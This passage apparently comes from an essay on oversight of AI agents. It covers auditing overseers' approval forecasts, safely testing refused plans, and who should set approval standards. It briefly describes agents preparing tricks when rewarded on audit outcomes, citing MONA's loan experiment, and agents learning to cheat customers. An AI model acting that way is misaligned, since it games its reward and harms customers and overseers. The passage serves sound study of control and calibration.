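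Finally, developers can check overseers' forecasts later. An overseer who approves a plan would record the chance that it succeeds and the chance that it causes harm, and an auditor would compare these forecasts with what happened. If the plans an overseer rates at 90% succeed only 60% of the time, the overseer is too optimistic. Looking only at approved plans would repeat the problem with payline studies, so the auditor should also pick some refused plans at random and run them where they can do no damage. Overseers would then answer for good plans they refused as well as bad ones they approved, which would reduce the lopsided blame that makes people cautious.

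The results of these audits should not be used to reward the agent, because that can restore its incentive to prepare tricks, as it did in MONA's loan experiment. Using them to correct the overseer is safer, but can indirectly cause the same problem. For example, an auditor might see that a certain kind of plan earns high profits and tell the overseer to approve more of them. If the profits came from cheating customers, the next round of training will teach the agent to cheat. Auditors therefore need to find out how a plan succeeded before they treat the overseer's doubts as a mistake.

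Someone also has to decide how strict the standard for approval should be. The Yang–Mills committee came to think a short, fixed delay before release was worthwhile, but Douglas and colleagues concluded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, pending an open discussion among physicists. An overseer of AI plans has a similar conflict of interest, since a strict standard protects the overseer from blame and a lenient one saves work. The people who would be harmed by a disaster or a lost discovery have a better claim to set the standard.
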